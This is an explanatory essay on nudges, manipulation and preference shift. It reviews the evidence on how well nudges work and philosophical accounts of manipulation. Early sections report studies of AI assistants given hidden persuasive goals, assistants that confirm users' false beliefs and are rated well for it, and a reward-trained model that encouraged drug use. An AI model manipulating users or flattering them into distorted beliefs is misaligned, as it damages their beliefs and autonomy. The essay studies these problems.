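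The experiment had six conditions. The assistant had a hidden goal in four of them, harmful in two and beneficial in two, and used tactics such as flattery or fear of missing out. It had no hidden goal in the other two. In three of the six conditions, the assistant also used the participant's personal profile.

Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose assistant had no hidden goal. The net movement was much smaller, roughly 3 points going by the paper's effect size of 0.148 standard deviations. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Giving the assistant a harmful goal doubled the odds that participants moved toward the harmful belief. If 30% would have moved that way otherwise, doubling the odds would raise that to about 46%.

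Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted. The assistant also got its goals from the researchers' instructions, whereas the worry about training is that a model might acquire such goals from ratings. The experiment is evidence about how much damage a model with such goals could do.

Shen and colleagues scored the conversations with existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. A filter like the one Williams and colleagues used could therefore remove replies that sound manipulative but miss others that change people's minds.

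### What users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe form was the potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under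 1% of those about software development.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret something don't always return to the chat to say so.

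The classifications are less certain than the decimals make them look. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Anthropic's summary describes severe potential as a state in which a person's judgement is "fundamentally compromised", and a transcript is usually not enough to establish that.

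In conversations that risked leaving users with false beliefs, users typically sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built further claims on its answer. Most of these conversations escalated, forming a self-reinforcing loop within a single chat. Claude rarely invented facts and more often endorsed what the user already suspected, including elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution.

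Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to these models. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have begun to leave ratings.

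In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a distorted belief. The share was well below average where users had made value judgements or taken actions that didn't fit their own values, often with signs of regret. Users therefore tend to rate a conversation lower when they notice harm, but can otherwise reward it.

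Whether an assistant learns this behaviour from those ratings depends on how its developer uses them. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the model choose the best from larger and larger sets. Choosing from more replies barely changed how likely the winner was to be disempowering, so the model's scores neither favoured nor penalised such replies much, at least on these prompts.

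Claude sometimes confirms false beliefs, and people often like it when it does. No one knows whether any deployed assistant has learned to change its users because changed users are easier to please. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, but such a change might take months and many conversations to appear.

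## What a nudge is and how well nudging works

Governments and employers also influence people through small changes. Unlike most feed operators, they usually want a particular result, such as more saving or fewer missed appointments. Many took the idea from *Nudge*, a 2008 book in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that such changes can help people without restricting their choices.

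### Testing the definition

Thaler and Sunstein use the term "choice architecture" for the way a situation presents people's options. They define a nudge as any part of that architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid".

| Case | Keeps every option | Keeps incentives much the same | Easy and cheap to avoid | Nudge? |
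|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out | Yes | Yes | Yes, if opting out takes one short form | Yes |
| A cafeteria puts fruit at eye level and cake lower down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dentist sends patients a reminder to book a check-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A government taxes sugary drinks | Yes | No | No | No |
| A subscription renews itself, and cancelling takes a long phone call in office hours | Yes | Yes in money, no in time | No | No |

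The pension plan and the subscription both rely on people doing nothing, and they differ mainly in how hard it is to leave. If the employer hid the opt-out form or demanded three signatures, the default would stop being a nudge, but the definition doesn't specify how much effort is too much. "Significantly" is just as vague, since a charge of a few pence for a plastic bag can change what shoppers do while costing them almost nothing.

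Thaler later called obstruction like the subscription's "sludge". *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of inconvenience at 0.67 standard deviations and the effect of defaults at 0.58. These averages come from only five and fourteen results respectively, and the margins of error are wide (0.14 to 1.19 and 0.17 to 1.00). Still, making one option inconvenient may work about as well as making the other the default, so the "easy and cheap" clause excludes a powerful method.

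Taken literally, the definition covers only attempts that succeed, so a letter that changes nobody's behaviour isn't a nudge. Researchers who ask whether nudges work use the word more loosely, to include attempts that fail. A nudge also doesn't have to benefit the person. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till is nudging, and so is a feed that moves a post up two places to get a click.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

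Thaler and Sunstein call their programme for using nudges well *libertarian paternalism*. It is paternalist because the planner tries to make people better off, and libertarian because they can opt out. People must end up better off "as judged by themselves", so the planner may not substitute her own idea of a good life. A cafeteria that steers a diner from cake to fruit fails this test if he knew the risks and would still have preferred the cake. Dung (2025) points out in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* that a nudge toward healthy eating has this kind of drawback whenever people like the healthier food less.

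In a 2018 reply to critics, Sunstein distinguished three situations. Some people already know what they want, and a nudge such as a clear road sign helps them get it. Others, such as a smoker who wants to quit, have an aim but lack the self-control to pursue it. In the third situation, people would be content with any of several outcomes, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. A new employee whose employer enrols her at 3% of her salary may be happy with 3%, and might have been just as happy with 6%. If she would approve of either rate, her own judgement can't be used to decide which was right. This problem would arise more often if a long series of nudges could change what people want.

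### The argument that influence is unavoidable

The main defence of nudging runs as follows:

1. Anyone who offers people options has to present them in some way.
2. The presentation affects what people choose.
3. So anyone who offers options influences choices, whether or not they mean to.
4. Nobody wrongs people by exerting an influence that they can't avoid exerting.
5. So a planner who picks the most helpful presentation, and leaves people free to choose otherwise, wrongs nobody.

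The first premise is true of cafeterias and forms but not of every nudge, since a dentist can choose not to send a reminder. The second is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is much stronger for defaults than for the wording of letters. The weakest point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth, because a planner who can't avoid having some influence can still avoid having this particular one.

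The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised this objection in 2010. They argued that although something will always affect people's choices, that doesn't make it acceptable to shape those choices deliberately by using flaws in how people decide. Deliberate shaping that bypasses rational persuasion reduces people's control over their own deliberation, even if every option stays open.

Sunstein has replied that an arrangement left to chance, custom or a seller's interests is no more respectful than one an official has thought about. Officials can announce what they are doing and answer for it, and many nudges, such as clear information, help people deliberate. Officials could avoid aiming at a particular result by requiring everyone to choose, with no default, but Sunstein objects that this forces a decision on people who would rather not make one.

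These replies show that deliberate influence can be better than the alternatives, but they don't show that unavoidability justifies it. The operator of a feed could use the first four steps too, because posts have to appear in some order and the order affects what people read, but that doesn't make it harmless to rank posts to provoke anger. The planner, unlike the operator, claims that her arrangement helps people, so she needs to know what would help them.

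The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2012 that libertarian paternalism doesn't sufficiently respect how much people's values differ. Suppose that 70 of 100 employees would be better off in a pension plan by their own judgment and 30 would not, perhaps because they have expensive debts to repay. Half of each group never changes the default. Requiring staff to opt in leaves 35 people out of a plan they would have wanted, while automatic enrolment puts 15 people in a plan that doesn't suit them. Automatic enrolment is better unless a wrong enrolment does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a missed one.

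Sunstein sees the planner's ignorance as a reason to prefer nudges to commands. A compulsory plan would keep in all 30 of the people it doesn't suit, while half of them would leave if it were only a default. That is a good argument against compulsion, but the other 15 get little from a freedom they never use, and the planner still has to know roughly how many people fall into each group and how badly each mistake would hurt them.

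The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86% of employees hired under automatic enrolment at one American company took part in its pension plan, compared with 49% of those hired the year before. But many of the new participants kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

### Nudges in journals and in government

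Few nudges are as powerful as that default. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published trials with those run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. The units shared the results of all their trials, most of them unpublished.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
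| People | 505,337 | 23.5 million |
| Share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect of a nudge, in percentage points | +8.7 | +1.4 |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect that the median nudge's test could reliably detect, in points | 6.3 | 0.8 |

The small academic samples matter because of *publication bias*, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave the rest unpublished. Suppose a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, and a trial can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The result will be statistically significant only if chance pushes the estimate above about 4.4 points, three times the true effect. If only significant results are published, every published estimate of that nudge will be far too high.

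DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials with no significant result were one tenth as likely to be written up and published. Without this bias, the academic average would fall to 3.9 points, closing about two thirds of the gap with the government trials. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since the academic ones more often involved personal contact or changes to the choice on offer. Researchers also overestimated the effect of nudges. In a survey, the median academic expected the government nudges to add 4.0 points, while the median practitioner expected 1.95.

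The comparison leaves out changes of default, so 1.4 points is the gain governments get from redesigned letters, emails and reminders. Even a gain this small can be worth having, because rewording a letter to 100,000 people costs almost nothing extra and would lead about 1,400 more of them to act.

### The dispute over publication bias

In early 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a much larger review of nudging in the journal *PNAS*, covering 447 effects from 212 publications. They reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to put a typical nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who had not been nudged. They estimated that correcting for moderate publication bias would reduce the average to 0.31.

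That July, the same journal published *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), a letter that reanalysed the data with several correction methods, giving most weight to those that fitted best. The last column below shows how many times better the data fit an average effect of zero than an average effect of some other size. A value near 1 means that both fit about equally well.

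| Kind of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction (95% interval) | Support for zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.95 |
| Information, such as comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 33.8 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 9.1 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 1.1 |

The letter's title is accurate but easy to misread, because the data for nudges as a whole fit a zero average and a real effect about equally well. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. Their case against information and reminders is much stronger than their case against defaults.

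Szaszi, Higney and colleagues were similarly sceptical in a second letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022). Dung says that Mertens and colleagues did not dispute the substance of the criticism in their reply.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of research, defends at least some of the original findings. Of the effects that Mertens and colleagues collected, 91% were positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire, which would mean that researchers hid those results. But the same data could come from a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do almost nothing, a few work well and hardly any backfire. DellaVigna and Linos also found the bell-curve assumption too restrictive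 for their trials.

The post then averages only the effects that go in the intended direction and gets 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the correction. This supports the claim that some nudges work, but it is less useful to an official deciding whether to send a letter. Even if true effects were scattered evenly around zero, the positive half would have a positive average, and the official doesn't know in advance whether her letter's effect will be in that half.

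The mix of studies is also a problem. Data Colada, another research-methods blog, argues that averages like 0.43 are meaningless because they combine results that can't be compared. The largest effect that Replication Index examined, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria whose customers ate more when it served bigger portions. Everyone who finished a dish got the same score, which inflated the effect by making the differences between people look smaller than they were. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8. A bigger portion is also arguably not a nudge, since it changes the option itself.

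P-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant, can partly offset publication bias, although one would expect it to exaggerate effects further. If journals publish almost nothing but significant results, small adjustments can get modest estimates into print that would otherwise have gone unpublished, and these lower the published average. Using the same data, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) estimate in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54% of the publication bias in nudge research, though their method also relies on a bell curve.

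The government trials don't need these corrections, because they include the failures. By a standard conversion, a rise from 17.3% to 18.7% is an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. That is close to Maier and colleagues' corrected average of 0.04, but it is based on far more people and is clearly above zero. A small positive average effect for messages and reminders, with large differences between individual nudges, fits the evidence better than either of the original headlines.

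### Newer reviews

Later work has mostly found similar results. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 earlier reviews covering 6,327 randomized trials. The average effect was 0.173 standard deviations before correction and 0.063 afterwards. The data include financial incentives and training as well as nudges, so the figure for nudges alone could differ. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covered 89 studies of health messages about what other people do, and found a small benefit that disappeared after correction.

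Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates of attempts to make people's behaviour greener without paying them. After correction for bias, the average effect was zero, and the data favoured no effect over some effect by more than 60 to 1. But nearly all of that support depended on one type of correction, which treats larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias. Without it, the data favoured neither conclusion. Only 11 of the estimates were in the review's own "nudges" category, and their corrected average was 0.17, with an interval from zero to 0.45.

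Dung argues that even if most nudges are weak, they are no less objectionable, because weakness reduces their benefits without reducing every objection to them. A government that secretly tries to influence citizens avoids their scrutiny even if hardly anyone responds. This seems right about secrecy but less so about people's control over their own choices, since a nudge that almost nobody follows takes away very little of that control.

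### What repetition and adaptation might add

Most of this evidence concerns nudges that stayed the same, often a single letter or email. A feedback loop can repeat a nudge, drop the versions that fail and tailor the rest to each person. In theory, repetition alone could have a large effect. In the average government trial, about 1.7% of the people who would not otherwise have acted did so because of the nudge. If a weekly letter had the same effect each time on those who had not yet acted, take-up would rise from 17% to 66% in a year.

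Real letters would almost certainly do worse, because the first few reach people who only forgot, and later ones go to people who don't want to act. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) reports that nudges have less effect on people who start with little motivation. People may also stop opening the letters.

Selecting the most effective nudges could matter more than repeating them. Kaiser and colleagues' corrected effects average 0.063, with a spread of 0.129. If an operator drew ten methods from a bell curve with those values and measured each one precisely, the best would have an effect of about 0.26 on average, four times the typical one. DellaVigna and Linos also note that an agency can adopt the most successful nudge from each trial. The low averages are therefore a poor guide to what a platform can achieve by testing thousands of variations on millions of users. It could also choose a different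 method for each person and keep adjusting it as they respond, which some writers call a *hypernudge*.

Few studies have tested adaptation directly. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 233 students at a Beijing university received weekly messages about their electricity and hot water use for five weeks. Two groups got only a report of their usage, one as text and one as an image. For the third group, a language model added suggestions based on each student's profile, recent consumption and earlier messages. Compared with the text group, these students used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room per day, and their saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher. Their hot-water savings were smaller and not statistically significant. The image alone made no clear difference.

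Small trials like this one, with fewer than 80 students in each group, tend to exaggerate effects, and the electricity analysis included only 169 of the 233 students. The comparison groups also received no advice, so the extra savings might have come from tips that would have worked just as well without being tailored to each student. Testing this would require another group that received good weekly advice without personal adjustment.

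## What makes influence manipulative

Critics of nudges often call them manipulative, and they say the same of feeds and chatbots. The charge is hard to assess because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. They mostly agree that it differs from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. But these differences aren't enough to define manipulation, because some harmless influence, such as dressing up for a job interview, is also neither rational persuasion nor coercion.

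Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" wouldn't help much either. To decide whether a pension default is manipulative, people would first have to decide whether it is wrong, which is usually what they wanted to find out. Most philosophers therefore avoid making manipulation wrong by definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). They look for another feature that would explain why it is so often objectionable.

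### Four accounts and their counterexamples

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a cognitive bias or a low mood, and the practice is more worrying when they tailor it to one person, but only hiddenness is strictly necessary. One example is a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". The paper argues that using this information to time advertisements would clearly be manipulative, because few teenagers would know why an advertisement had appeared at that moment. Facebook denied targeting advertisements this way.

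Klenk (2021) responds in *(Online) manipulation* with cases of open manipulation, including one from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he does not hide his aim. She relapses after a stressful event, her work suffers and he gets the promotion.

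Another account is that manipulation bypasses reason, as in the popular idea of subliminal advertising, where a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink. Most manipulation doesn't bypass reason. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife of infidelity, and his scheme works only if Othello reasons from the evidence to a conclusion. One could widen the account to cover every influence that isn't strictly rational, but it would then include wearing smart clothes to an interview or asking a bully to imagine being the victim. Sunstein takes a position in between, calling an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Susser and colleagues point out that how much is sufficient is a question about values.

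In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed what *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential account of manipulation. On this account, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. The ideals are the influencer's own, so a manipulator must be trying to produce what he himself considers a fault.

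A case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill is a problem for this account. Janice plans a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike seems to have manipulated her, but he believes that she ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his standards her guilt is not a fault. If the account used objective standards instead, it could cover Mike, but it might also cover someone who spreads a false rumour in good faith.

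In a 2025 book, Noggle extends the idea to pressure, defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes. A parent who gives in to a nagging teenager may be acting against her better judgement, which is also a mistake. But a parent might sensibly decide that peace is worth the price of a phone, in which case the teenager has nagged her into buying it without inducing a mistake.

Klenk's own account concerns how the influencer chose the method. An action is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

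1. The influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The influencer disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride meets both conditions if he would have made the same appeal even if it gave the buyer no insight into whether to buy the car. A father who sings to calm a frightened toddler also meets them, though few people would call that manipulation. Klenk accepts that the account covers much of parenting and selling, because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong in itself. This answers the counterexample, but it means we can't use the account to identify which of these cases are objectionable.

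### Five test cases

Small details can change a verdict, so the cases need to be specific:

- An employer enrols new staff in a pension plan because this raises participation. A letter explains the arrangement, and anyone can leave by filling in a short form.
- A health ministry puts photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets because it thinks they convey the danger better than statistics do.
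- A platform moves hostile political posts down its users' feeds so that they will feel warmer toward the other party. It keeps this quiet and, as in the reranking experiment on X, most users don't notice.
- A feed ranks posts by predicted engagement and makes its users more hostile to their political opponents. Nobody at the company meant this to happen.
- A user asks a chatbot whether mental health apps actually help people. The company has secretly instructed the chatbot to sell paid ones.

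In their experiment on hidden goals, Shen and colleagues paired the question about mental health apps with the claim that paid tools generally work better than free practices.

The table uses Sunstein's version of the bypassing account and Noggle's account from 1996.

| Case | Hidden influence | Too little deliberation | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
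| Pension default | No | Yes, for staff who never think about it | No | Yes |
| Graphic health warning | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Unnoticed calming of hostility | Yes | Yes | No, if the platform thinks the hostility is excessive | Yes |
| Feed that polarizes by accident | No | Yes | No | Yes for the engagement, no for the hostility |
| Chatbot with a hidden sales goal | Yes | Depends on how it sells | Yes | Yes |

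The pension default is manipulative on Klenk's account even though the employer means well. The employer may care whether staff have good reasons to save, but it picked a method that works whether or not they see those reasons. The ministry, by contrast, picked its photographs for what they convey. If it had tested twenty pictures and kept the one that cut sales most, regardless of what smokers learned from it, the same picture would count as manipulation. Whether the picture makes smokers deliberate is an empirical question, since some may think harder about the risk while others may just put the packet away in disgust.

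On Noggle's account, whether the platform is manipulating its users depends on what its managers believe. If they think users are angrier at the other party than the facts justify, they are trying to correct a fault. It is manipulation if they think the anger is justified and want calm only to please advertisers, because they are then trying to create a fault. The case is also less clear for Susser and colleagues than the table suggests. When they discuss nudges, they call them manipulative if they are hidden *and* exploit vulnerabilities, and moving provocations out of sight arguably protects a vulnerability. But their final definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

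The chatbot might compare prices, cite studies and answer objections, all selected to favour paid apps. Users could then reason carefully from slanted evidence, as Othello did, but they would still wrongly believe that the advice was impartial, and the company is relying on that belief.

### Whether manipulation must be covert

Susser and colleagues reply to cases like the colleague who encourages a relapse by arguing that if she couldn't resist, he coerced her. If she could, she was "moved by bad reasons" and the decision was still her own. They compare the case to friends parading fine martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. She knows what her friends are doing, so she can weigh it, resist it or knowingly give in.

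This saves the definition but stretches the concepts on either side. Susser and colleagues describe persuasion as the model of respectful influence, and a campaign to make an alcoholic relapse hardly fits that description. Their reply also assumes that people who know about an influence can treat it like any other consideration. Klenk imagines a moderate Republican, Marianne, who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away more resentful of the left. Marianne is invented, but her experience is common enough, as when an advertisement makes people hungry even though they know why it does.

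It can also be unclear what has to be hidden for influence to be manipulative. Sunstein asks whether a government would have to disclose the psychology behind graphic warnings on cigarettes. Susser and colleagues answer that people need only a rough idea of why the warnings are there and how they work. Smokers can guess that health officials want them to stop. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that smokers would drink instead, that guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. By this standard, telling users that an algorithm ranks their posts would not be enough if the platform was also trying to change how they felt about a political party.

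Klenk also objects that a covertness requirement makes manipulation depend on the victim. If the buyer saw through the salesman's trick, no manipulation would have taken place, and we might be tempted to respond to manipulation by educating buyers instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues can largely avoid this problem because they focus on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's trick can be a manipulative practice even when it fails.

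The two accounts lead to different conclusions about ordinary app design. Uber's app has told drivers who were about to stop work that they were only $10 away from earning $330. Susser and colleagues judge this not manipulative because the pressure is neither hidden nor closely targeted. On Klenk's account, the message is manipulative if Uber chose it because it keeps drivers on the road, regardless of any reasons they might have to stay or stop.

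The relapse and guilt trip examples are convincing enough that covertness is probably not necessary for manipulation. Covertness still matters morally, because a driver who sees the pressure can ignore it or complain, while users who don't know about a reranking can do neither.

### Whether an algorithm can manipulate

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional. They argue that people expect to be unaware of some causes of their behaviour, but don't expect somebody to be meddling with their decisions. On this view, a feed that polarizes its users by accident may be harmful, but it doesn't manipulate them.

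The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour. It could settle on tactics that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, and they would affect the user in the same way. That makes it odd to insist that manipulation requires intention. But if intention were irrelevant, a grey winter that made people buy more chocolate might count as manipulating them. Some philosophers compromise by saying that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like".

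The philosopher Marcia Baron suggests, more usefully, that manipulation can consist of an aim combined with recklessness about how to achieve it. This fits a company that asks for more engagement and leaves an algorithm to find the means. It also helps with the table's split verdict on the feed. Hostility is a side effect if it has no effect on engagement, but if angrier users click more, making them angry is one way the feed achieves the company's aim, even though nobody chose it. Rossi's model works this way, since most of the extra clicks come from moving the reader's opinion.

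Recklessness also depends on what the company knows. If its own researchers report that the feed is making users hostile and the company changes nothing, it can no longer call the hostility an accident, even though the algorithm is the same.

In 2021, Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people because most machines couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. This argument is now much weaker for chat assistants, which can explain in detail why someone should or shouldn't buy a product. It remains plausible for a ranking model that only predicts clicks. Klenk's test can also be adapted to an assistant's training by asking whether a reply would have earned the same reward if it had shown the user no good reasons. The answer is yes for a model that learned from thumbs-up ratings to encourage drug use.

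### Influence for the person's own good

Sunstein begins *Manipulation* with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this would change the emotions they expressed. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. On the hidden-influence account, cheering users up without their knowledge is just as manipulative as making them gloomy.

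Susser and colleagues defend this result with another story about martinis. A woman who worries about her weight plans an evening of drinking, although she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say the friends manipulated her because they secretly steered her decision, even though the new decision was better by her own standards. They offer the story as a counterexample to Noggle's account, since nobody tried to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. On Klenk's account, the friends didn't manipulate her if they chose the articles because they contain good reasons not to drink. That verdict seems fairer, since she could judge the articles for herself.

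Under most accounts, manipulation that benefits the person is still manipulation, though the benefit may help justify it. Barnhill's definition, however, refers to effects that are typically against the person's interests. Shen and colleagues also separate whether influence is manipulative from whether it is justified, and count assistants with hidden goals as manipulative even when those goals are beneficial.

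Manipulation can be objectionable even when it has good results. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may have done the right thing overall, but an honest way of helping would have been better. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always some moral reason against the act, which other reasons can outweigh. According to Massimo Renzo, the wrong remains because even a well-meaning manipulator imposes his own end, that the other person should reach her goal, instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

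*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds an argument from welfare, that manipulators replace the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who probably lack important information. This objection applies to the platform that calms its users. It may know that average feelings toward the other party have warmed, but it can't tell whether a particular user was angry because of a meme or because that party had just closed her local hospital.

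Some philosophers don't accept that manipulation is even presumptively wrong. Sarah Buss argues that it leaves people to make their own choices, and that much of it is harmless or valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen points to the small manipulations that put nervous guests at ease and make social life run smoothly. These examples are persuasive for friends and lovers, who can influence each other in turn, but much less so for a platform and its users.

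### Do nudges give people reasons?

The bypassing account supplies the most common argument against nudges, and the philosopher Neil Levy rejected its central premise in 2019. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An influence bypasses reason only if it works through a process that doesn't respond to reasons.
2. Many nudges work through processes that do respond to reasons, even if they are quick and unconscious. For example, people may take a default as a recommendation.
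3. It is rational to give weight to a recommendation from someone who is likely to know.
4. So well-designed nudges give people reasons, and refusing to nudge can mean withholding them.

If Levy is right, the pension default need not bypass employees' reasoning. A new employee who thinks "they've presumably chosen something sensible" is relying on a kind of testimony, much as she would if a colleague told her to join. The same argument applies to a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear the survival rate, possibly because they infer the surgeon's opinion from the choice of words.

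One reply is that this describes only some of the people a nudge affects. An employee who never opened the letter received no recommendation and stays in the plan because nothing prompted her to leave. Participation figures such as Madrian and Shea's can't show how many employees followed advice and how many never thought about it.

Critics can also point out that the default would work just as well if the employer had picked the plan because the fund manager paid it a commission. Levy can fairly answer that lies also exploit trust in testimony, yet nobody concludes that honest testimony bypasses reason. But this answer makes the defence conditional. A default gives people a good reason to accept it only if whoever set it is competent and wants to serve their interests, and people often can't check either.

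The more serious difficulty is that a hint is harder to question than a statement. If the surgeon says "I think you should have the operation", the patient can ask why. But if the surgeon only hints at this by choosing one statistic over another, the patient may not realize there was an opinion to question, and may be swayed by it anyway. Levy's argument therefore weakens the claim that nudges bypass reason, but it doesn't show that they treat people as openly as plain advice would. It also leaves Klenk's verdict on the pension default unchanged. The default may convey a recommendation, but the employer chose it because it raises participation, and would have chosen it even if it conveyed no recommendation.

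### Verdicts that don't depend on the definition

Of the five cases, the chatbot is the clearest example of manipulation. It is manipulative on every account except possibly the one based on deliberation, and then only if it sells by argument. The graphic warning is the clearest example of acceptable influence, as long as the fear it causes is proportionate to the danger and the ministry chose it to convey that danger. An exaggerated picture would fail Noggle's test.

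The other cases depend more on how manipulation is defined. Whether the pension default is manipulative depends on whether it is enough that people can see and escape the influence, or whether the employer must also have tried to show them why they should save. For the unnoticed calming of hostility, the main question is whether secret influence is objectionable even when it leaves people with fairer attitudes. Whether the accidental polarization is manipulative depends on how much intention manipulation requires, and on whether the hostility is what keeps people clicking.

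Critics of a system don't always need to settle such questions first. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If a company's feed makes millions of people more hostile, and the company never checked for this, those people could accuse it of negligence whether or not it manipulated them.

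## When small steps change what a person wants

Accounts of manipulation mostly deal with one act of influence at a time, such as a sales pitch or a pension default. A feed acts on the same person thousands of times, and the series can change what she wants even if no single item does much. This is a *preference shift*, and it goes further than an ordinary nudge such as a road sign, which slows a driver down but doesn't change her wish to get home early. A feed can lead a reader who used to prefer news to want short clips instead.

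### Nudges that follow people

*‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) introduced that word for nudges that software personalizes and keeps adjusting using data about how people respond. Yeung, a legal scholar, contrasts Google Maps with a speed hump, which is the same for every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps tracks the car and the traffic, and works out a new instruction if the driver ignores one. It also uses data about other people, and its operator can keep the driver's data for other purposes.

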